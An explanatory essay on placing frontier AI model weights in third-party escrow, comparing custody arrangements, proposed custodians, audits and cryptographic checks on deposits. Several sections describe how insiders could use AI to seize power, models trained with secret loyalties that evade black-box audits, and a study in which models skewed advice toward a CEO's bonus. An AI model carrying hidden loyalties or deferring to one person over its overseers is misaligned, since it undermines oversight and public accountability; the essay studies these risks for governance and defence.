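# Escrow of frontier AI model weights with a party other than the developer

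## What it means to put model weights in escrow

Escrow of model weights is an arrangement in which someone other than an AI model's developer holds the weights, or the keys that unlock them, and allows their use only on agreed conditions. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Escrow proposals concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. These proposals serve different purposes, and an arrangement that serves one well can be useless for another, so it matters which copy of the weights goes where and what the developer can still do afterwards.

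### The file and its holder

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps, over months and on thousands of specialised chips, until the outputs are good. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the result as "what amounts to a single computer file".

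Producing a frontier model's weights costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but storing them costs very little. *Proof of retention*, a LessWrong post, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundant copies, which is one ten-thousandth of a $100 million training bill. The weights are also easy to use. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes them as the developer's accumulated investment in "a compact, executable form", which a competitor could reuse or sell access to at negligible marginal cost.

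Whoever holds the weights file can run the model (inference) or train it further to change its behaviour (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning matters for safety because many of the limits on what a model will help with come from training and are stored in the weights. Someone with the file can train them away and pass on the unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. Copying or deleting the file takes no special skill. A licence does little to restrict any of this once the file is out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to the alleged military use of Meta's freely downloadable models, which Meta's licence terms prohibited.

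Running a model requires hardware as well as the weights file. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the downloadable model Kimi K3, recommends using sixty-four or more accelerators (chips built for AI computation) to run it, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). A thief would have to find those chips, but the head of a frontier lab already has them. This is one reason why some escrow proposals focus at least as much on the risk from the lab's own leaders as on theft by outsiders.

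### Escrow in the software trade

The word "escrow" comes from commerce, where a neutral party holds something valuable until an agreed event occurs. Software firms use a version that outwardly resembles the AI proposals. A company licenses a program its business depends on, but the supplier keeps the source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit. If the supplier goes out of business, nobody else can repair the program, so the customer and supplier sign a contract with a neutral third party that stores the code. *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, Baldia's practice note for lawyers, calls the supplier the depositor, the customer the beneficiary, and the third party the escrow agent.

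The agent gives the customer the code only when a release event occurs. The standard example is the supplier's bankruptcy, and others are abandonment of the product and serious breach of the support contract. The customer notifies the agent in writing that such an event has happened. The agent tells the supplier, usually within five business days, and the supplier then usually has thirty days to object. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent releases the code. If it does, the agent keeps the code until both sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides. Baldia advises including a confidentiality clause that forbids the agent to use or disclose the code throughout the escrow.

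Buyers have learned not to assume that deposited code works. *Source code escrow*, a chapter in the purchasing manual of Virginia's state IT agency (VITA), advises public bodies to have someone compile the code and test the result. It also notes an advantage to having the customer pay the escrow agent's fee, since a bankrupt supplier may stop paying it.

Software escrow protects the customer against loss. The supplier keeps its own copy and continues to use it, and the contract does not try to prevent this. Using escrow to restrain an AI developer would require something the software trade does not provide, and a thirty-day objection period would be no use against someone who intends to act immediately.

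### Three arrangements and one night

Suppose the chief executive of Marlow, an invented lab, wants to use its newest model, which is finished but unreleased, to plan a covert campaign against a minister who intends to regulate the company. Without any escrow, she needs only sufficient access rights to the lab's servers, or one engineer who will follow her orders. She can copy the weights to a spare cluster, fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, set thousands of copies to work on the plan, and then delete the altered model and the logs.

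Under **backup escrow**, the custodian holds a copy and Marlow keeps its own. The chief executive can still do everything just described without delay, but the custodian's copy helps afterwards. If she deletes the original model, the custodian still has the copy. If she quietly alters the version that Marlow's customers use, an investigator can later compare it with the deposit and find the difference.

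Under **exclusive custody**, only the custodian holds a usable copy. Marlow's staff use the model through an interface that the custodian runs and logs. The chief executive can submit requests like anyone else, and the model may still refuse them. To remove the refusals, she has to ask the custodian for a fine-tuning run, and the custodian can say no or insist on a second signature. She cannot delete the model either. These limits do little if the conditions let one executive order any fine-tuning job without review. They also cover only what Marlow handed over, so a version saved late in training and left on a forgotten disk would serve her almost as well.

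Under **key custody**, Marlow stores the encrypted weights on its own machines, and the custodian controls the keys that decrypt them. The chief executive can copy the encrypted file but can't run the model without the keys. She can also destroy the file, and unless someone kept another copy, the custodian's keys are then useless. Chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so once the custodian has released the keys for the day's work, the weights are protected only if Marlow can't read the decrypted numbers inside its machines.

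### The danger from inside the lab

Exclusive custody is a heavy burden because it would involve the custodian in nearly everything the lab does. Training, inference, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings all need direct access to the weights (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). The case for accepting that burden rests largely on a danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, describes in detail. The report considers future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It asks how one person or a small group could use them to take over a state, even an established democracy. It starts from the premise that even dictators have always needed other people, such as soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and officials, who can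 leak. Sufficiently capable AI removes that need, and the report describes three routes by which this could lead to a coup.

**Exclusive access** is the route that custody affects most directly. A few organisations already control frontier development, and Davidson and colleagues expect access within each of them to narrow. When they wrote, many employees could use versions of a model with few safeguards. They expect labs to restrict this access as models become more dangerous, and fewer employees to need it as AI takes over the research. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. They estimate that if AI matched the human brain in computing efficiency by 2030, the largest company could run between a million and ten billion copies. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled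 Coups*, Davidson says the advantage lies both in controlling powerful AI and in being able to deny opponents anything similar.

Against this, the report recommends security that holds against a lab's most senior people, with logged interfaces and permissions that need several parties. Exclusive custody goes further because an outside custodian, unlike a second approver inside the company, does not work for the executive being checked. One could object that a determined leader would find a way to get rid of the custodian too. Davidson and colleagues face the same objection to their own measures. Their answer, which seems fair here too, is that many people would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose, so a barrier can do much good without being unbreakable.

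A more awkward problem is that some misuse would look like ordinary work. The report acknowledges that planning a coup can be hard to distinguish from legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern may show up only across many sessions. A custodian who guards the file but never looks at the requests would not stop such misuse.

A model has a **secret loyalty**, in Forethought's phrase, if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular person's interests without disclosing it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, says that researchers can already train such loyalties into downloadable models, as proofs of concept, in a form that evades black-box auditing, which examines only a model's outputs. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before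 answering some politically sensitive queries, though that alone does not show that anybody intended it.

Davidson and colleagues worry most that a chief executive could have each generation of AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, until a descendant runs military equipment. Davidson suggests in the interview that it might be enough for 10 per cent of an automated force to be loyal, if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis.

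Custody helps with part of this. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* defines the integrity of an AI system as the absence of unauthorised or secret edits to its weights, training data or training infrastructure. A custodian can protect the weights from the moment of deposit. The report suggests using a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters the file. Several parties keep the fingerprint in separate places. But a loyalty introduced during training is already in the file when the custodian receives it, so the fingerprint will still match. An official record that nobody has touched the weights could even make a compromised model seem more trustworthy than it is. Finding such a loyalty is a job for auditors with access to the training data and code. Holding one generation of weights also does not protect the next one while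 the lab is still training it.

The remaining route is **singular loyalty**, in which AI systems openly answer to the head of an institution. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, or a lab might replace its senior engineers with systems that follow any lawful instruction from management. Nobody has to steal or alter a file. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) offers some evidence that a milder bias of this kind can arise without anyone training for it. In 5,757 trials, eight AI models were asked whether a fictional company should cut an investment. All had instructions to be objective, and the trials changed only whom the model reported to. The chief executive would receive a bonus if the company reached an earnings target. When the company was about to miss it, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1 percentage points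 of the budget, compared with a further 4.3 for models reporting to an outside auditor.

The gap between the two groups is small and only marginally significant (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), and three of the eight models did not cut significantly more for the chief executive's bonus. Biased investment advice is also very different from a coup. Still, custody of the weights does not change the reporting line, so a custodian could keep the file safe while every running copy deferred to one person.

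### Custody and command

Custody means possession and care of a thing, and command means the authority to decide on its use. A party can have one without the other. A source-code escrow agent has custody of the code but no right to run it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian commission had custody of the United States' atomic weapons, while the president decided whether to use them.

Custody is harder to separate from command for model weights than for bombs. A bomb can serve its owners' purpose while sitting in a vault for years. A model is useful only while it runs, so a custodian with the only usable copy has to handle requests continually, and it exercises some command whenever it sets a rule about which requests go through. If the custodian can only refuse requests, neither it nor the developer can act alone. If it can also run or alter the model on its own initiative, it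 has gained the power that the scheme took from the chief executive.

Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the likely plotters, and they warn that a single centralised AI project would create a single point of failure. A single custodian that held every lab's weights and was free to use them would come close to being one. Who could be trusted with the role is a separate question, but no choice of custodian is reassuring until the limits on its control over the weights are clear.

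### Theft, preservation and treaties

The most common reason for locking up weights is to prevent theft, especially by foreign states, rather than to prevent a coup. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute that found current security practices insufficient and doubted that even large investments would stop the best-resourced attackers. To address this threat, the SL5 standard describes "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each sit inside a single building, run only authorised software and limit how much data can leave. A developer can build these itself without involving a third party or reducing its chief executive's powers. Backup escrow makes theft slightly easier because it gives thieves a second copy to target. Key custody protects better against theft because a thief who takes the encrypted file still needs the keys.

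Others want to make sure that retired models survive. *Proof of retention* describes early models as attempts to create new minds, and argues that a checkable promise to keep them would help people and future models trust and bargain with each other. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its released models for at least the lifetime of the company. The post notes that a lab could delete a model without anyone knowing. It proposes that labs periodically prove mathematically that they still have the file, and calls this "strictly safer than escrow, because no new copies are ever created".

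Extra copies of the weights are dangerous. But a proof can only show that a file is gone, not restore it, and Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does. Software customers invented escrow to protect themselves if a vendor went bankrupt, and a backup copy held by a third party would also preserve the weights if a developer did. Preservation alone is no reason to take the working copy away from the developer.

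International agreements are another motive for escrow. A treaty that limited what countries may do with AI would require inspectors to know where models are running, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that they would have to monitor every instance. It suggests confining the weights to a few physical sites, under security that another party can verify and that protects against insiders. Treaty inspectors and people who fear a coup both want security that the developer's own staff cannot secretly bypass. The paper cautions that security strong enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

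## Proposals for who should hold the weights

Hardly anyone has published a full plan for who should hold a frontier model's weights. The word "escrow" is rare in these debates, and *Proof of retention* mentions the idea only as the riskier option. Many more writers discuss a government taking charge of AI development, or several countries developing AI together. Either arrangement would take the weights out of a private company's sole control, but most of these writers don't explain where the weights would be stored, who could unlock them, or what the engineers could do with them day to day.

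Two plans describe how the weights would be locked. Forethought's would split the encrypted weights among allied states, and one from a group of mostly independent researchers would give an oversight body control of the key. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would let an international body request copies of some models. The remaining proposals only imply custody.

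### A government department or laboratory

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has put all development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area) in a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this would be a good idea and asks how to make it less dangerous if it happens. Presumably the government or a contractor acting for it would hold the weights, and private labs would have whatever role the government gave them.

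The safety features in her proposal mostly concern who makes decisions. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Auditors inside the project would check how its managers handle risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Another division would plan for crises such as the theft of the weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

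These measures restrict what the project's leaders may order much more than they restrict access to the weights. A project director who ignored the board would be breaking the law, and staff might refuse to help. But he could still run the model unless the project had also secured the weights against its own leaders.

The usual reason for wanting the state involved is the risk of theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the country's frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. This is a good argument for government help with security, but it doesn't show that a department should be the custodian, because a lab could accept government vetting and counterintelligence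 and still hold the weights itself.

A looser kind of state control is sometimes called soft nationalisation. In 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it judged too good at hacking for general release, and let selected firms use it to find and patch weaknesses in important software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats this as a precedent for releases in which access, custody, monitoring and coordination with government are part of the design from the start. Anthropic kept the weights, so an arrangement like this can give the government a say over who uses a model without the government holding the weights.

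### A private trustee

Software escrow agents are obvious candidates because they already store valuable code under contract. However, there doesn't seem to be a detailed plan for giving a private firm exclusive custody of a frontier model, and one would be hard to write. A software escrow agent has a customer who depends on the deposit and will sue if the agent misbehaves. Escrow meant to stop a chief executive from misusing a model would instead benefit the general public, who have no contract with anyone, so a regulator or court would have to act on their behalf. The firm would also become responsible for every hour of the lab's work, probably while the lab was paying its fee.

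A private firm could hold a backup much more easily, and release it to a named successor if the developer went bankrupt. *Proof of retention* prefers periodic proofs that a lab still has its weights over escrow, but concedes that a lab could register a file full of zeros and keep that instead. An outside auditor therefore has to confirm that the registered fingerprint belongs to the real model. A private firm could do this too, without holding the weights.

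### A neutral body

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways for the world to stop any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computing. One mechanism, called model locking, is a form of key custody. The weights stay encrypted during training, and an oversight body grants the key. The developer can still train and test the model, and the rules may require several parties to authorise its release jointly.

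This scheme leaves the lab's daily work almost unchanged, which is both its attraction and its weakness. Marlow's chief executive would have trouble releasing the model, but she only wanted to use it privately, and a broad definition of testing might let her. The scheme would protect against her only if the permitted tests were narrow and somebody outside the company could see them. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that mechanisms of this sort, which need changes to the hardware, are not all ready for use.

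*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, makes a Coalition Technical Body responsible for verification. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, supervises it. The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations), slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 had needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

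The agreement mainly controls chips and training rather than weights. Companies keep ownership of their chips and can continue running existing models in monitored data centres. For medium-sized training runs, the state concerned must hand over checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), including the finished model, whenever the technical body requests them. Officials may then test the model at the body's facilities. This is at most backup custody, and it covers only models small enough to be allowed under the treaty.

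Two provisions of the draft may conflict. One requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives or generates about compliance to the United States and China, unfiltered. The other bars states from accessing models they did not train without the owner's permission. Negotiators would have to decide whether a checkpoint counts as information under the first provision. If it does, each power could obtain the other's models through the supposedly neutral body.

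### Several states together

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes the most specific custody arrangement, though its author presents it as work in progress and expects the details to be wrong. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project.

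The project would contract one or more existing labs to do the development. It would own the resulting models, and a lab would get commercial rights only if the members voted to grant them. Half of the computing would be in the United States. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. The leaders of all founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. Both measures are meant to guard against the United States taking over the data centres once AGI exists.

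Two thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need five partners to unlock the weights. It would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders, so none could pass if the United States opposed it. Yet six of the other eight founders could combine their parts and decrypt the weights without it. A drafter could prevent this by making the American part indispensable, but that would give the United States a permanent veto over decryption.

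A harder problem is that the contracted lab needs usable weights every day for training and inference. As Forethought describes the plan elsewhere, the United States would run day-to-day operations, and other countries would have a say in only a small number of decisions. If the founders decrypt the weights once and leave them running, an American government that seized the buildings would have access to the decrypted weights, unless the chips themselves kept them secret. The split protects only the stored file, so the founders would have to rely on the kill switches to guard against seizure of weights in use.

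Other proposals for joint projects are less definite. A comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes that the original Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, and suggests that an AGI version might distribute only encrypted pieces of the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that "bridge powers", countries that cannot match the leaders in scale, pool resources, including for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies under American leadership. These last two projects would produce weights that someone must hold, which implies joint custody, but neither proposal settles its terms.

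### Four questions for a custodian

These plans are too uneven to compare in detail, so the table compares the types on four questions. The row for a neutral body follows the MIRI draft, and the row for several states follows Forethought's plan.

| Custodian | Who can remove it? | Who pays it? | Can it run the model itself? | What if it colludes with the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government department or laboratory | Usually the head of government; the legislature, by changing the law | Taxpayers | Yes, if it has or can obtain the computers | Courts, legislators, the press and staff who refuse are the only obstacles left |
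| Private trustee | The parties to the contract, or a court | The lab, a customer or a regulator | Only by renting chips | The lab has its model back, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Neutral body | The United States and China, acting together | The same two states | Yes, in its test facilities | Either state can veto its decisions, and each runs its own checks |
| Several states | No rule for expelling a founder | Members, in proportion to their equity | Yes, if six of nine founders agree to decrypt | The lab needs the help of six governments |

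Who pays the trustee matters most when the trustee is private. The case for having someone other than the developer pay is stronger here than in software escrow, because the trustee may have to refuse requests from the developer that provides its income. A levy on all developers, collected by a regulator, would reduce that dependence. It would also let the regulator choose the trustee, and a trustee that a government selects and finances begins to resemble a government department.

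The director-general of MIRI's proposed technical body would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The council could recall the director-general only by consensus, so neither of the two powers on it could do so alone, which protects the custodian from capture by one of them. The council must also agree on the budget, and each member can veto the body's decisions, so a quarrel between the two could leave the body in place but unable to do much. If such a body held weights, much would depend on what happens to them by default when the council disagrees. If they stay locked, a quarrel stops the work of every lab that relies on the body, but if the default is release, either power can get them released by refusing to cooperate.

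Collusion looks hardest in the joint project because six governments would have to take part, though that number is a little misleading. Five of the nine founders in Forethought's proposal were chosen partly because they already share sensitive information with one another, and those five would need only one more government to collude. Six governments that are used to following the strongest of them are a much weaker safeguard than six independent ones.

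### Does escrow only move the power?

The main objection applies to all of these custodians. A sufficiently capable model gives decisive power to whoever controls its use, and escrowing the only usable copy transfers that power from the lab to the custodian. This helps only if the custodian is safer than the lab's leaders. Giving the copy to the state may make things worse, because the state already commands the army and the police.

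How much power a model confers depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. If three other labs have models nearly as good as Marlow's, a custodian who holds Marlow's weights has a valuable asset but no decisive advantage. A custodian who holds every lab's weights, or the weights of a model with no rivals, could have one. Forethought's plan aims to create a model with no rivals by banning frontier training elsewhere and paying for much larger training runs than companies would attempt. The plan lists concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of such a project compared with regulated private development. This objection is strongest when a model has no rivals, and the plan relies on the split weights, the votes and the kill switches to contain the risk.

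A party that holds the weights controls their use only under some arrangements, such as exclusive custody. Under backup escrow, the holder is instead a second party who could misuse the model, unless someone else keeps the key to the backup. A party that holds only a key can refuse access to the weights but has no other power over them.

There is a serious case that the state would be a worse custodian of the weights than the lab's leaders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains why the usual checks are weak in the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement. Much of the work is secret, legislatures often lack access and expertise, and companies often can't see what officials do with their models because the contracts forbid them to keep the data. Soldiers and officials also restrain governments by sometimes refusing orders.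 In 2024, South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something much worse. As AI systems replace soldiers and officials, fewer people will be able to refuse.

Scher and colleagues give the strongest answer to the charge that their own agreement would help authoritarians. They concede that its monitoring powers could be abused. But without any agreement, they expect superintelligence to come from a private company with minimal public oversight, where perhaps one to ten people would control it. A government at least has elections, courts and laws that apply to it. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that security hawks find powerful AI in everyone's hands intolerable, while many others are almost as appalled by the measures a state would take to prevent it.

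It is frightening for ten unaccountable people at a company to control a frontier model. But they have no army, and a head of government who wanted to misuse their model would need their cooperation or would have to coerce them openly. Exclusive custody by a department that answers to that head of government removes this obstacle. I think a critic would naturally say that the objection succeeds against that arrangement. The defender's best course is to change the arrangement, which can be done in three ways.

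One proposal is to divide the weights among several parties so that none has the whole model. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) suggested this before the current proposals and measured how much training a party with only some of the parameters would need to restore the original performance. In tests on image recognition and on agents that play Atari and other games, recovery was harder for the game-playing agents. It also depended less on how many parameters were missing than on which ones, so the share of parameters a party holds is a poor guide to how much training it would need to recover the model.

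*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a design in which each participant computes with only part of the model, and the weights keep changing so that parts gathered at different times don't fit together. The security argument assumes that any attacker has far less computing power than the system as a whole. This is reasonable for a crowd of small participants but much less so for a government.

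*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that if several parties can each stop a shared system, they may stop it so often that it becomes useless and no longer worth sharing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines shared model governance as an arrangement in which training or inference needs the agreement of all parties, so any one party can block either. A two-thirds rule like Forethought's avoids this, but it lets six parties overrule three. Having no single holder is a good defence against one defector but does little against a bloc.

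Another option is to choose a custodian without the computing power to run a frontier model, such as a trustee with a vault but no data centre. This would deter a dishonest employee. However, a custodian with money could rent the chips, and any custodian could pass the file to someone who has them. A state already has computers, so it could only promise not to use them. The lesson from software escrow is that somebody must test the deposit, and a custodian that can't run the model can't tell whether it works. Somebody else would have to do the testing, and would briefly have the model.

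The most convincing proposal is key custody, which gives the custodian a veto over use of the weights but no right to use them itself. The custodian could still abuse its position by delaying one lab to favour another, or by withholding a key until it gets something in return. These harms are real, but an idle model can't be used to plan a coup, and the lab would notice a refusal, whereas it might not notice secret use.

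A veto becomes dangerous when the person who controls it is exempt from it. A president who could withhold keys from every private lab while government systems ran freely could deny opponents comparable AI, which Davidson counts as part of a plotter's advantage. A custodian would therefore need the same veto over the government's own frontier models, and its keys would need to be split among holders who don't answer to the same person. Under both conditions, the custodian would have much less power than the lab had before. The remaining risks are that enough key-holders conspire, or that a slow or timid custodian does ordinary damage.

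### Ball's case against government control

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, raises a different objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written in 2026 after the Mythos announcement. He asks whether models this capable should stay under government control, and says they are both weapons and the next big thing in business software. He argues that a country has to spread frontier AI quickly through its whole economy to win the AI race, and that locking it up would defeat the purpose.

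He gives practical reasons against nationalisation. A government project might struggle to employ foreign nationals, who make up as much as half of the researchers at frontier labs. It would have worse access to private capital, and taxpayers who already dislike privately funded data centres would hardly want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on public ones. He also rejects a licensing regime like the one for medicines, because the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one body to judge, and both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on that body. Such a regime would be "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology".

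Ball argues against nationalisation and licensing, and not all of his objections apply to escrow. His points about talent and capital mostly don't apply to a key custodian, which hires no researchers and builds no data centres. They do apply if the weights are held exclusively in a government building, because researchers need direct access to the weights and the government might require security clearances that many of them couldn't get. His worry about diffusion applies to any custodian, and more strongly the slower the custodian is.

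His point about scope is the most useful one for designing a custodian. A custodian could apply a purely procedural rule, such as requiring a permanent log and approval from two separate organisations for every fine-tuning job, without taking a view on biology or cyber warfare. If it had to decide which jobs are dangerous, it would face the same impossible range of questions as Ball's licensing body, and the same lobbyists. This is a strong reason to keep a custodian's discretion narrow. But a procedural custodian would also approve a harmful job that had the right signatures, so much of the judgement would be left to the signatories.

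### Audits and verified limits instead of custody

Ball's own recommendation is a compromise in which developers would keep their weights but would have to be open about the most serious risks. The federal government would pay for specialised testing of frontier models, and private organisations such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Apollo Research would check whether companies' claims about their safeguards are true.

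A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that regulators look at the developer as a whole instead of at each model. This would cover matters that no test of a model can reveal, such as how the company handles its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for insiders who sabotage its critical systems. The framework could work with light or strict rules. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, similarly hold that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

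An outside examiner may not need a copy of the weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools. The institute wanted to test a model on biology questions without revealing them, and Anthropic wanted to keep its weights secret. OpenMined put both into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that neither side could look into. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The parties used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of questions, so the trial tested the procedure without risking real secrets. Running a frontier model this way would take much more work.

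In a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework for AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the framework's obligations need to be met in sequence and have prerequisites it doesn't state. Third-party audits, evaluations for severe risks, and transparency reports that people can compare across companies all depend on such prerequisites. A law that simply orders companies to undergo audits may therefore achieve little at first.

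Audits have two large advantages over custody. They leave the weights where they are, so no new party gains the power to use or block the model. They can also cover what happens before any deposit, such as someone planting a secret loyalty in the model.

Audits can come too late. Marlow's chief executive needs one night, and an auditor who visits every quarter will at best discover afterwards what she did, if she left the logs intact. Permanent monitoring by outsiders would shorten the delay, and fear of discovery would deter some people, but not someone who expects to be in power by the time the report comes out. Only a lock that such a person can't open alone would make a difference, and auditors would still have to check that it is on the right file and that no second copy exists.

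## Depositing the weights and checking the deposit

A custodian needs to know that it received the right model, that the file stays intact, and that nobody else has a usable copy. Cryptography makes it easy to check that the file is intact. Checking that it is the right model takes some investigation. Confirming that nobody else has a usable copy is much harder, and a custodian who arrives after training has finished may never be able to do it.

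### What goes into the deposit

Suppose Marlow agrees to place a backup of its newest model with a custodian. The custodian may have to run the model years later without Marlow's help, so it would need more than the weights.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | There is no model to run |
| Tokenizer, the table that converts text into the numbers a model takes as input | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
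| Configuration: the model's layout, its numerical precision and the settings for choosing each word | The software can't put the weights in their places, or runs the model differently from Marlow |
| Inference code | Somebody has to rewrite it, and small differences change the answers |
| Auxiliary safety models, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers | The model runs without part of its protection |
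| Training checkpoints and a record of the order of the training data | The model runs, but nobody can retrace how it came about |

It is easy to restore a model with the right weights but slightly wrong settings, and hard to notice the mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions two recent cases. Several companies sell access to Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model that anyone can download. Some of their versions scored only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version on rough measures of how the model called outside tools. At Anthropic, a bug that went unnoticed for weeks stopped the service from picking the most likely next words, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

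Virginia's advice to compile and test deposited source code therefore applies here. The custodian should start the model from the deposit alone, without help from Marlow's engineers, because needing their help would mean that something is missing from the deposit. The custodian should then compare the model's answers with a set that Marlow recorded beforehand.

Marlow would probably resist handing over the checkpoints. A backup works without them, and a checkpoint from late in training is nearly as dangerous to lose as the final model. But an auditor who suspects that someone planted a secret loyalty during training would want to see them. As a compromise, Marlow could keep the checkpoints and deposit only their digital fingerprints, which would let the auditor detect whether a checkpoint had been swapped.

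### Fixing the file's identity

Such a fingerprint is a hash, the output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common function, produces a hash that can be written in 64 characters, however long the file is. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

On the day of the deposit, Marlow computes the hash on its own machines and the custodian computes it again on the copy it receives. If the two match, both sign a record. They can publish the hash because nobody can recover the weights from it. Years later, anyone with the record can check whether a file is the deposited one without trusting either party.

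A hash identifies a file, though, and one model can exist as several files. Labs often convert weights to a lower numerical precision, which is called quantisation, so that the model costs less to run. The converted model gives similar answers but has a different hash. If Marlow deposits the full-precision weights and serves customers a 4-bit version, the published hash won't match the version customers use. Marlow should deposit both versions, or deposit the full-precision weights with the conversion program so that the custodian can reproduce the 4-bit version.

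The hash of an encrypted file shows only that the file hasn't changed. A custodian who can't decrypt the file can't tell whether it contains Marlow's model or random noise, so someone independent has to watch the encryption.

### Proving that the file is still there

Marlow will want to know that the custodian still has the file. Asking for its hash wouldn't show this, because a careless custodian could keep the 64-character hash and delete the terabytes of weights.

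*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) defines a proof of retrievability as a short proof that whoever holds a file still has it in a form the owner could get back. In the simple version that the paper presents first, the owner hashes the file with a secret key before handing it over, and keeps the key and the hash. Later the owner reveals the key and asks the holder for the same hash, which the holder can compute only by reading the whole file. Each key works once, so the owner needs a stock of them.

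Juels and Kaliski reject this version as too demanding for archives, but it would work quite well for a few models. Reading a four-terabyte file at two gigabytes a second takes about 33 minutes. Keys and answers for a weekly check over thirty years would fill about 100 kilobytes, and preparing them would take about five weeks of processor time, which many processors could share. There is a more serious problem when Marlow has to prove that it still has its own weights. Marlow can't prepare the answers itself, since it could then keep them and delete the file. An auditor has to prepare them while it has access to the weights.

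The lighter method is to check a random sample of the file. In Juels and Kaliski's scheme, the owner encrypts the file, hides small check blocks at random places in it, and later asks the holder for some of them. The holder can't tell check blocks from ordinary ones, so it can't keep only those. In the scheme Ateniese, Burns and colleagues describe in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the owner instead attaches a small tag to every block. The holder combines the requested blocks and their tags into a proof of slightly more than a kilobit, and the owner can repeat the check any number of times.

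Suppose a fraction *f* of the file is missing and the owner asks about *c* random blocks. Each block is intact with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that every one of them is intact is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *c* times. The chance of detecting the loss is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*

If 1 per cent of the file is missing and the owner asks about 460 blocks, the chance that none of them is missing is 0.99^460, or about 0.0098, so the owner detects the loss about 99 per cent of the time. The odds are very slightly better if no block is repeated. The formula does not depend on the size of the file, so 460 questions work as well for four terabytes as for four gigabytes.

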